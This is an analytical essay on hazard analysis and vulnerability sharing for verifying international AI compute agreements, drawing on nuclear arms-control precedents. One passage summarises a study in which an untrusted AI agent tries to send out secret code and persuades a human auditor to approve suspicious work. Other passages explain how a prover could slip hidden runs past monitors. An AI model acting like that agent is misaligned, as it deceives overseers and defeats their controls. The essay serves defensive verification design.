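The late challenge could arise from deadlines that each look reasonable. Suppose the prover must keep its traffic for 30 days. The verifier draws samples once a week, its analysts have 10 days to examine them, and a legal panel has 14 days to approve a challenge. If everyone takes the full time, the challenge to the oldest traffic arrives after 31 days. The prover has already deleted that traffic, as the rules allow. If missing traffic counts as a failed challenge, the verifier will accuse an honest prover. If the verifier excuses it, some violations will go unexamined.

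A component-based analysis would probably miss this, because nobody is late and no equipment has failed. An FMEA might include a row for lost storage, but the usual remedy, a second copy, would not help because the prover would delete both copies on schedule. A better remedy is for the verifier, as soon as it draws the sample, to order the prover to keep the traffic.

A list of components would also miss the early end to the pause, because the list leaves out a message that nobody designed. The control structure has no message telling the national authority that the investigation is over. The authority might therefore treat two weeks of silence from the verifier as clearance, while the verifier assumes that the pause will last until it says otherwise.

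An analyst drawing a fault tree would probably include the missing challenge, but might call it "human error" and stop there. In an STPA, the analyst has to explain why it was missing. Perhaps the treaty body criticised the verifier for false alarms, and the verifier responded by raising its alarm threshold from 1 to 3 per cent of a cluster's power. A hidden run that used 2 per cent would then not set off the alarm, although the sensor was accurate and the staff followed their instructions.

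A false accusation is the failure that a component-based analysis is most likely to catch. In the earlier FMEA of a network tap, a drifting clock led to one. STPA also covers what the verifier believes when a mismatch appears, and what feedback, such as the equipment's fault log, would help it distinguish a fault from cheating.

A fault tree can include events such as a late challenge as easily as a broken sensor, once somebody has thought of them. The case for STPA is that its questions make an analyst more likely to think of them.

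### Controllers that are also adversaries

Young and Leveson introduced a security version, STPA-Sec, in 2013. The handbook keeps the same four steps for security, but in the last step the analyst also considers whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in a controller's decision rules, or could forge, alter, block or read its commands and feedback.

Some adversaries would not need to do any of these things, because they could obstruct verification while staying within the rules. A prover could answer every query on the last permitted day until the traffic expired, or leave harmless faults in its equipment unrepaired until the verifier tired of investigating them.

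In an AI agreement, the national authority is both a controller and a possible cheat. The analyst should therefore examine its decisions twice, assuming first that it is honest but mistaken and then that it wants to evade the treaty. An honest authority that lifts a pause too soon needs better information, but a dishonest one already has that information, so the verifier needs a check that the authority cannot override, such as a sensor that reports directly to the verifier.

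Analyzing leaks may need another kind of diagram, since a control structure shows commands and feedback but not every route that data can take. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* adapts the method to follow data flows, on the grounds that STPA-Sec leaves out problems that do not affect safety. The paper is about software updates for vehicles, but the adaptation would suit a treaty in which the prover worries that its model weights could leak.

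### Comparisons on the same system

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that fault trees, FMEA-type analyses and other older methods found, along with many more, and cost much less. They also report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

Research for the nuclear industry reached a more modest conclusion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US organisation that does research for power companies, sponsored a comparison of six approaches to analysing digital control systems, and a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meeting record reports that none was sufficient alone. The four main approaches were STPA, two forms of FMEA, and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial event. Another NRC document says that STPA "can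 be more effective" than FMEA or fault trees for hazards with systemic causes.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear research centre, combined fault trees with STPA in a method called HAZCADS. Fault trees had done poorly at finding new kinds of failure in digital equipment, where STPA excelled, but neither method alone could find, evaluate and rank the hazards. HAZCADS therefore puts unsafe control actions into a fault tree.

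Williams and Clark tried it on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators. The top event was the loss of both generators. An ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, and the combined tree had 256:

| Contents of the cut set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 14% |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 | 39% |

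The 36 hardware-only cut sets matched those from the ordinary tree. The last row means that the plant could lose its water supply without any hardware breaking. Ten of the system's 18 digital components could contribute to the loss, so the operator could focus its security work on them.

The ordinary tree left out the digital failures, and adding them by any method would have lengthened the list, so the sevenfold increase does not mean that the combined method was seven times better. There was also no accident record to check the 220 new cut sets against, because the system was invented.

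Sandia has also applied systems theory to nuclear safeguards, the kind of checks the IAEA carries out. *A Systems-theoretic Framing For An Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, And Security* describes case studies of spent-fuel transport, small modular reactors and portable reactors. It reports that analysing safety, safeguards and security together helped identify conflicts and gaps between them. AI verification has similar conflicts, such as between sealing an enclosure and repairing the chips inside it.

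The most relevant recent application to AI is *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). In its scenario, an AI company uses an AI agent for internal research but does not fully trust it, and wants to stop it from sending out secret code. Mylius lists 14 entities, six losses and 18 hazards, then examines four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, the responsible team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure and because security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work.

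Mylius compares these results with a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not draw a fault tree of the same scenario. The exercise is therefore good evidence that STPA can find organisational causes in AI systems, but not that other methods would miss them. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

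### Objections and replies

Many of the favourable comparisons come from people with a stake in the method. Leveson and Thomas teach STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for the comparisons it cites. Thomas also co-wrote the account of a trial at Google that Mylius uses as evidence, and he reviewed Mylius's draft. This does not make the findings wrong, but the EPRI work deserves more weight because it compared several methods and did not conclude that STPA was best.

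STPA also produces no cut sets, so it cannot show which events, alone or in combination, are sufficient for a loss. Leveson and Thomas reply that the analyst can trace every unsafe action to particular losses and give priority to the worst. That ranks actions by their consequences, but not by how many other safeguards would have to fail. Berger's *STPA Guide* offers optional extensions and lists the risk priority number, which is a product of scores, among its keywords. Multiplying scores would bring back the defects that critics found in FMEA.

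The results also depend on the control structure the analyst draws. Leveson and Thomas argue that small mistakes in it rarely matter. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will overlook it in the third step, but should still find the problem in the fourth, when considering missing or delayed feedback. This argument does not apply to a controller missing from the drawing. An analyst who does not know that a contractor sets the alarm thresholds will not examine the contractor's decisions in any later step.

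System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also takes skilled time. Mylius numbers the control actions in the AI scenario up to at least 24, so an analyst would have to consider at least 96 combinations of control action and type of unsafe control action before writing any loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for writing those scenarios, the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there.

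In reply, Mylius points to the trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this judgement was made in hindsight. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and that AI systems could do some of the routine work. A company or treaty body could also limit the analysis to the losses it fears most.

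### Putting unsafe actions into a tree

HAZCADS suggests a way to use both methods on a verification design. One analyst draws the control structure and lists the unsafe actions, while a colleague draws the fault tree. They then add the unsafe actions to the tree as events whose causes they have not yet explained, and find the minimal cut sets.

In the earlier example of three layers that share a signing key, the tree for a missed run reduced to T = K + F·N·S. Let U be the first unsafe action in the treaty example, and suppose that it applies to the evidence from all three layers. Even if every layer records an anomaly, the verifier does not challenge it, so

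T = U + K + F·N·S

The verifier's decision is now a single point of failure alongside the key. Williams and Clark do not assign probabilities to unsafe actions, so the 0.05 used here for U is invented for illustration. With separate keys, including U raises the chance of a missed run from 0.0069 to 0.057. A fourth layer would reduce it only to 0.051, so the designer would do better to improve how the verifier decides.

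This combination could also save time, because the analyst could begin with loss scenarios for the unsafe actions in the smallest cut sets and leave the others until later.

Unsafe actions in the same cut set may share a cause. Suppose a violation escapes only if the verifier ignores both a power anomaly and a traffic anomaly. The tree shows a cut set of order two, but one instruction to avoid false alarms could lead the staff to ignore both. The analyst therefore needs to compare the loss scenarios for the two actions before treating them as independent. NEI 20-07, a guidance document from the US nuclear industry's trade body, takes a related approach by pairing probabilistic risk assessment with STPA to control systematic failures, including common-cause failures.

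## Completeness and disagreement between analysts

Fault trees, FMEA tables, dependency graphs and control structures contain only what their analysts thought to include. Before relying on such a map to declare a verification design free of single points of failure, a state would need to ask three questions:

- Does the map contain every relevant failure?
- Would another competent team draw the same map?
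- Does the map match the system that engineers actually built?

Analysts can agree on a map that is incomplete. Two teams with the same training, for example, might draw identical maps that omit the same supplier. Even a complete map of a design becomes wrong as soon as a technician adds a cable without recording it.

### Failures that a team overlooks

Researchers need a list of correct answers to measure completeness. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students work in teams to analyse a digital newspaper system with STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats. STRIDE covers the same six kinds of threat as FMVEA and comes with a catalogue of threat trees, which the students used as checklists. Experts then counted the correct and incorrect threats each team reported, and the applicable threats from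 the catalogue that it missed.

Ten student teams took part in the first two years. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36 per cent of the threats that applied to the system. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls, and the figures were 76 and 31 per cent. The students generally didn't find STRIDE difficult, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

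The averages conceal large differences. Three of the first ten teams chose the same part of the system, the one that customers and advertisers use:

| Team members | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Missed threats | Share of applicable threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 45 | 25% |
| 4 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 63% |
| 5 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 96% |

The largest team did best here, but another five-person team, working on a different part, found only 27 per cent. Teams that spent longer did not find more.

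Professionals might have done better than these students. But the experts took their list of correct answers from the catalogue, so a threat that wasn't in it did not count as missed. The true share of threats found could therefore be lower than 36 per cent.

Even an incomplete analysis can be useful. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. In the first set, they all assumed the system could somehow confirm its users' identities, although their instructions asked them to address this. In the second, they wrote rules on passwords, secure transmission and session time limits. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because it comes from only four teams.

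Nobody has a complete list of the ways a nuclear reactor can fail against which to check an analysis. The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study used fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a reactor core was to melt. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should try to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. For this purpose, they called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

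The reviewers disagreed about whether the study passed this test. In the three years since its publication, nobody had identified an accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised warning of one, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some reviewers concluded that unknown sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex system.

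They did agree that the study had understated its margin of error, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. They also found its calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not review them properly. The NRC accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the numbers, arguing that the study had understated the risk by less than a factor of four at worst, and had most likely overstated it.

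In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. So a failure that analysts have identified can still cause an accident if nobody acts on it.

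The reviewers' test is reasonable for accidents, because a rare sequence that analysts overlook usually adds little to the total risk. It is less suitable for a treaty, because a prover that discovers one overlooked way to evade verification can use it every time, even if the map shows the other 99 ways and the verifier blocks them all.

### Two teams, two lists

In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams identified the same main steps, from prescribing the drug to monitoring the patient. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' severity and detection scores also differed markedly, so the trust's priorities would have depended on which team it asked.

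Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' findings with the trust's incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database, which neither team had listed. The evidence is limited because there were only two teams, only 14 of the 70 staff invited took part, and staff may not report every incident.

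The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) organised larger comparisons in the 1980s. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes one in which ten teams analysed the same set of problems for the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The teams had to identify failures with shared causes, model them and estimate their probability. Any differences in the results therefore had to come from the teams' methods, data and judgement.

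This was one of four exercises that Poucet (1991) summarises in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*. The others covered the reliability of systems, human error and sequences of events. Poucet (1988) reports in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise. The JRC wanted to measure the uncertainty in such analyses and eventually agree on common procedures. These should bring teams' results closer together, but they could also lead every team to overlook the same failure.

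A treaty body could run a similar exercise in stages. The teams would list failures separately, agree on a single list, and then score the failures on it separately. Comparing the first lists would show what each team had overlooked. Because the teams would all score the same list, differences in their scores would show where they disagreed about a failure they all knew about.

The choice of method also affects what a team finds. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed industrial experts using two threat-analysis techniques, one that considers risk early and one that considers it later. The experts who considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The number of threats a team lists is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the most serious ones.

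People seem to agree more easily on whether a given threat is real than on which threats to list. In the STRIDE study, two experts independently reviewed 260 threats and disagreed about fewer than 4 per cent. This is a good reason to merge separate teams' lists. The two hospital teams listed 83 different failures between them, 66 per cent more than either listed alone, though the merged list would still not have included omitted doses.

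### Whether the map matches the system

A researcher checked the hospital teams' maps by following pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks and spending two days in the laboratories. The main steps matched the maps. The researcher did not see some unpredictable events, such as doctors checking test results, and had to ask staff about them. Inspectors of a data centre would have the same difficulty with emergency repairs.

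A map that is accurate for one site may be wrong for another. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off. By the study's calculations, this made a core melt ten times less likely if the reactor failed to shut down after a disturbance. Many other reactors lacked this cut-off in 1975. Similarly, an analysis of one data centre, if applied to another, could miss an untapped cable there.

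Unwritten assumptions make such differences harder to notice. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) points out that analysts often leave their assumptions implicit. If the analysts of a verification design assume that all cables leave the building through one room, they should record that assumption as a node on the dependency graph so that an inspector knows to check it.

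In 2017 Maxime Audinot, Sophie Pinchinat and Barbara Kordy showed how to use formal methods to check an attack tree against a model of the system's states and the transitions between them. Each goal in the tree has a starting condition and an end condition. A program can then check whether the subgoals below a goal always achieve it, and whether they cover every way of achieving it that the model allows.

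Suppose a model describes a data centre with two outgoing cables, and the attack tree has a branch for each. A program could prove that the tree covers every way of getting data out of the modelled data centre. If the real building has a third cable, for its cooling controls, the proof is still valid for the model but doesn't cover that cable. Adding detail to the model reduces this danger but makes the check harder. A model with 30 components that can each be working or broken has about a billion possible states, and each extra component doubles the number.

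### Lists that computers generate

Computers can quickly list many failures. An early Microsoft tool for STRIDE generated a very long list of threats from a system diagram, and the user had to remove those that did not apply. Its successor no longer generated the list. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that applying the catalogue to every element of the students' diagrams would give an average of 214 threats per diagram, which they thought might be unmanageable. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram.

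A language model can draft attack trees or FMEA rows from a written description of a design, but someone has to check them. Checking 200 rows at five minutes each would take an engineer about 17 hours. That could still be quicker than starting from scratch, provided the list included failures that people tend to miss.

Researchers can test a language model as Scandariato and colleagues tested students, by counting its correct, incorrect and missing entries. Agreement with experts is a weaker test, because the experts' list may be incomplete. Suppose a system has 60 real weaknesses and the experts know of 22. A language model lists 40, all of them real, including 15 that the experts also found. A test that treated the experts' list as complete would count the other 25 as false and put the model's precision at 38 per cent, when the true figure was 100. Researchers therefore have to examine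 each extra entry before counting it as an error.

The test design should also be new to the language model. If its training data included a published threat analysis of the same design, the model might reproduce that analysis without being able to analyse an unfamiliar design.

Ten runs of the same model are less independent than ten teams. The lists may vary, but if the model has never encountered a certain kind of dependency, it may omit it every time. Different models could also share gaps, because companies train them on much of the same public text. Different SBOM generators can similarly all miss the same package.

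### Checklists and red teams

A checklist based on the hospital's incident database would have included omitted doses. But the STRIDE students had a checklist and still missed about two-thirds of the applicable threats. Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the checklist's length overwhelmed the students, since the trees for information disclosure and denial of service had up to 16 and 20 entries, respectively. Dividing a long checklist among several people might help.

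AI verification has had few incidents, so a checklist would have to borrow examples from other fields. It could include the library flaw behind Estonia's weak identity-card keys and the discontinued signing devices that forced ICANN to change its key. Teams should list possible failures themselves before they see the checklist, because seeing it first might narrow their search to the failures on it.

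A red team tests the system itself, so it can find mistakes in the map as well as omissions. A successful attack proves that a route to a violation exists, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose a system has a weakness that each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of exposing. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 11 per cent of the time, but ten attempts at essentially the same idea could all fail nearly 80 per cent of the time.

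The organisers can measure a red team's skill by planting flaws for it to find. For example, a team might find six of ten planted flaws and 12 genuine ones. If it finds genuine flaws at the same 60 per cent rate, there are about 20 of them and it has missed about eight. This estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the genuine ones, which is likely because the organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

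### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two teams' lists provides another estimate. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses, team B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's weaknesses. If the teams' finds are independent, team B should also have found about half of all the weaknesses, so its 15 suggest a total of 30:

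N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is sensitive to chance, because an overlap of eight would have raised the estimated total to 37.5.

Two teams are rarely independent. They may have read the same documents, taken the same courses or used the same checklist, so they tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and because the estimate divides by the overlap, it comes out too low.

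Suppose the system has 50 weaknesses. Thirty are apparent from the documents that both teams received, and the other 20 involve facts that neither team knew, such as who owns a supplier. Team A finds two-thirds of the first 30 and team B finds half of them, independently of each other. The teams again find 20 and 15 weaknesses, with ten in common, and the formula again gives 30. They believe that five weaknesses remain to be found, but 25 do.

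Other errors make the estimate too high. If four of team A's entries and three of team B's are false, and none of these seven is on both lists, the teams have found 16 and 12 genuine weaknesses. The estimate then falls to about 19, of which they have already found 18 between them. Giving the same weakness two different names raises the estimate by reducing the apparent overlap. So does specialisation, for example if one team examines only hardware and the other mainly people.

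For the hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which they had found 83 between them. Both teams overlooked omitted doses, which suggests that they tended to miss the same failures and that the true number was higher. But they may also have described some of the same failures differently, which would make 147 too high.

The method is least reliable for single points of failure, because there are usually only a few. If one team finds four and another finds three, with two in common, the estimate is six. If they have only one in common, the estimate doubles to twelve.

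## Sharing vulnerability analyses between distrustful parties

Two teams can merge their lists of weaknesses, or estimate what both have missed, only if they show each other what they found. In an AI agreement, the teams may work for rival governments. A verifier can use a map of weak points to decide what to repair, but a prover can use it to evade the regime, and a spy can use it to decide where to look for secrets. A government that finds a flaw may therefore prefer not to disclose it.

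### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose states A and B monitor each other with devices of the same design, and each has found a different flaw that would let it hide a violation. If a state discloses its flaw, the two sides repair it. If it conceals the flaw, it can cheat, which is worth 4 points to the cheat and costs the other state 6. The values are invented, and A's result comes first in each cell:

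| | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 0, 0 | −6, +4 |
| A conceals | +4, −6 | −2, −2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both states conceal their flaws and end up with −2 instead of 0.

The result can change if B might also discover A's flaw. In the left-hand column, where B has disclosed its own flaw, A's payoff from concealment falls from 4 to −2 if B finds A's flaw and uses it. With a probability *r* of rediscovery, concealment is worth 4(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 4 − 6*r* to A, so A does better to disclose if *r* is above two-thirds. Joint testing raises *r* because both teams examine the same device with the same instruments. Neither team can hide a flaw that both see, though either can keep an idea to itself and test it privately.

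Penalties for concealment might also help. If concealment had a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 16 points to outweigh the gain of 4. That chance could be much lower in practice, because finding a flaw does not prove that a government already knew about it.

Disclosure also has to lead to a repair. If the flaw is in hardware that nobody can replace, disclosing it lets B cheat too. A then gets −2, which is no better than if B were certain to find the flaw anyway. Replaceable devices therefore make honesty more attractive.

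States have good reason to report flaws that threaten them. A prover will want to fix a device that leaks its secrets, and a verifier will want to fix one that misses violations. A long list of reported flaws is therefore weak evidence that a state has reported the ones it could exploit.

### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A state, called the host, declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from its weapons programme. Inspectors from the monitoring party want to check this with a radiation detector, but the raw measurements could reveal how the weapon works. The host corresponds to the prover in AI verification, and the monitoring party corresponds to the verifier.

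*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of confidence. Authentication gives the monitor confidence that the equipment reports the true state of the item. Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment will not release its secrets. An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets out only an agreed answer. It helps with certification but makes authentication harder, because it also hides data that the monitor could use to check the answer.

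Both sides want to be the last to inspect the equipment in private. MacArthur and his colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, propose a way around this:

1. The two sides design the equipment together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. The remaining copies become spares under joint seal.
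4. The monitor examines its copy at home in any way it likes.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection, and then use it.

The host cannot safely alter a copy because it does not know which copies the monitor will take home to examine. Suppose there are ten copies, and the monitor takes one home and always recognises an alteration. The host's best plan is to alter five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance that the monitor will examine an unaltered copy and use an altered one. If the monitor takes three home, the host's best chance falls to 13 per cent.

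Random selection protects against changes to individual copies, but not against a flaw in the joint design, because the copy at home would still match its documentation. Both sides also have to guard the equipment closely between these steps. MacArthur and colleagues concede that this could be cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities "are not well understood". They also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, which a verifier of AI computing could not take for granted.

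### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system for placing surplus weapons plutonium under the agency's permanent monitoring. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes how they reduced the measurements to three yes-or-no questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. A device called AVNG would show a green or red light for each. According to *Testing the AVNG*, the version Russia eventually built had a mass threshold of 2 kilograms.

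The American and Russian experts wrote the specifications together, and the US team saw the plans and test results. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke 2010) reports that in the early stages they met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. But they never had to share an analysis of which measurements could give away secrets, because they assumed from the start that all three measurements needed protection. Luke, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, thinks Russia would otherwise have kept the Americans out of discussions of that question.

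Russia also kept American observers away from the device while it was operating. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day demonstration in June 2009 at a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov. The device and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room elsewhere. They followed the tests by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of them in the afternoons.

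To check that the video was genuine, the observers telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera" and looked for the response in the recording. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container.

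The device had an open mode for unclassified samples, which displayed the full measurements, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. A rigged device could have worked properly in open mode and given false results in secure mode. The designers therefore used two computers. One received the sample's classification status and controlled the display. The other made the measurements and could not receive any information from the first, so it had to treat every sample alike. A network tap that could not distinguish a verifier's test messages from ordinary traffic would offer similar protection.

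Authentication remained the main technical weakness. Luke says joint measurements of known plutonium gave the Americans some confidence but were not ideal. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself. If the agency had supplied the equipment instead, the United States and Russia would have tested it with secret methods. Mayhew notes that a state that rejected the equipment might not have explained why, or even returned it. This would have protected the state's methods, but the IAEA would not have known what to fix.

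The three parties agreed that they should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could do so. They had held 98 joint events in six years when new US and Russian administrations chose, in the words of Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), to "call it a success, and walk away". Laboratory work on the device continued for several more years. Luke concludes that rivals can design equipment together, but that this project took much too long and suffered from staff turnover.

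### Testing before there is a treaty

The UK–Norway Initiative (2007–2015) brought together a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Persbo and Bjorningstad recount in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that government experts from both countries met repeatedly with researchers from VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, to work on procedures for dismantling a warhead under inspection. Britain had both legal and military reasons to withhold warhead designs, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

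In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles, and Norway played the nuclear-armed host, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of weapons material. Rival states could rehearse AI verification in a similar way, on a cluster running a model that anyone can download. This can expose faults in the procedures, but it cannot show how a government would behave if it had real secrets to protect. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) says that verified nuclear disarmament on a global scale remains hypothetical.

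The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, had more influence on an actual treaty. It spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Much of its work concerned seismic data, which is easier to share than the traffic of an AI data centre because recordings of earthquakes reveal few military secrets. Much of the monitoring system now operates, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot take place until it enters into force.

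In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. He also calls it an imperfect model, because it took 20 years and worked within existing arms control institutions. For AI, he wants short testing cycles that might begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

There are good reasons to start the technical work early. Mayhew describes a common trap in which nobody does the work because there is no political will, and when that will appears, it fades before the work is finished. Harack and colleagues also expect early research to reduce the costs and security concerns of later AI agreements.

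### Five ways to share an analysis

The table compares five options for an AI agreement. A limited search found no worked precedent in arms control for the last two, though one may exist.

| Option | What it reveals | Single points it can find | What it may miss | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The whole design, to everyone | Flaws in shared designs, software and rules | Staff and suppliers at particular sites | Published AI proposals |
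| Jointly trusted panel | Detailed maps, to the panel | Dependencies that connect layers, sites and people | Anything a government withholds | Partial: joint work on AVNG |
| National analyses with exchanged conclusions | A verdict or an estimate | Flaws that one side can find alone | Dependencies that each side only half knows | Partial: planned secret tests of IAEA equipment |
| Escrow | Nothing until an agreed event | None until someone opens it | Flaws the depositor left out | No worked precedent found |
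| Cryptographic comparison of component lists | The matching entries | Shared parts, keys and listed suppliers | People, procedures and declarations | No worked precedent found |

Petrie and colleagues' *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes that flexHEG mechanisms be fully open source, so that all parties can audit and trust them. Publication attracts the most reviewers and avoids relying on a panel that could be corrupted. However, it gives attackers the same information, and few governments would publish the names of their guards or the routes of their cables.

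A panel could examine such details and combine what the two sides know. Its members would then know the weak points of every layer, so one dishonest member could leak them all.

Private national analyses avoid that risk, and a government can use the Livermore method of mapping evasion routes without its rival's help. But both governments can miss a single point of failure. Suppose the same laboratory tested the taps and the power sensors, but A knows only about the taps and B knows only about the sensors. If they exchange only their conclusions, each may report that it found no shared supplier.

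With escrow, each state would deposit a sealed analysis, to be opened on an agreed date or during a dispute. The deposit could show that a state already knew about a flaw, which would make penalties for concealment easier to apply. But a state that intended to exploit a flaw would leave it out. Whoever held the deposits could also leak them, unless the states encrypted them so that both had to cooperate to open them, which would let either state block the opening.

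Cryptographic comparison would reveal only the components that appear on both sides' lists. It shares the naming and secrecy problems of bills of materials, and a party could also add parts it does not use to its list to find out whether the other side uses them. Limiting the number of comparisons would reduce this probing. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole regime could control its leaks against a hostile state.

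The panel is the best of the five at finding single points of failure, because it can trace a dependency across organisations that would not show each other their records, but it also does the most damage if it fails.

### Protected methods or public criticism

Daley proposes giving the most sensitive red-teaming to a panel whose members have security clearances or are trusted by both sides. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and their ranges of uncertainty. The two sides would agree in advance on which threats to test, disclose who paid for the work, and have others replicate it independently. Less sensitive tests could be public.

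His argument is partly political. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each number depended on how much uncertainty the government would accept, as well as on seismology. Opponents of a ban could also argue that an explosion might be muffled in a large cavern. The effect was real, but Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes as exaggerated their claims that it could weaken the seismic signal 300-fold.

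A published range could make such exaggeration harder. If a panel reported that a regime would miss a training run of a certain size between 5 and 20 per cent of the time (invented figures), a critic who claimed that evasion was easy would have to explain why the range was wrong. Governments would still have to decide whether 20 per cent was acceptable.

However, outsiders could not check how the panel reached its range. Daley accepts that the arrangement fails if the parties do not trust the panel, its handling of their information or its account of the results. Even a range can help a prover decide how to cheat. Separate figures for hidden clusters and for hidden work in known clusters would show the prover which method to choose. A single figure for the whole regime would not, but it would give critics less to examine.

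MIRI instead invited public corrections to its draft design for checking known data centres. Cankaya invokes Cunningham's law, the saying that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. Public review draws on people whom no panel would think to invite, and mistakes are easy to fix while the design is still on paper. But specialists who know the most effective attacks may be unable to discuss them in public, and a government that hopes to use such an attack has no reason to report it.

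The two approaches suit different stages. Before the equipment exists, nobody can exploit its flaws, so public criticism of a general design carries little immediate risk, provided the designers correct the flaws before they build it. Once the equipment is in place, an attacker could immediately use a map of a particular data centre's guards, cables and keys, which makes the case for Daley's panel much stronger.
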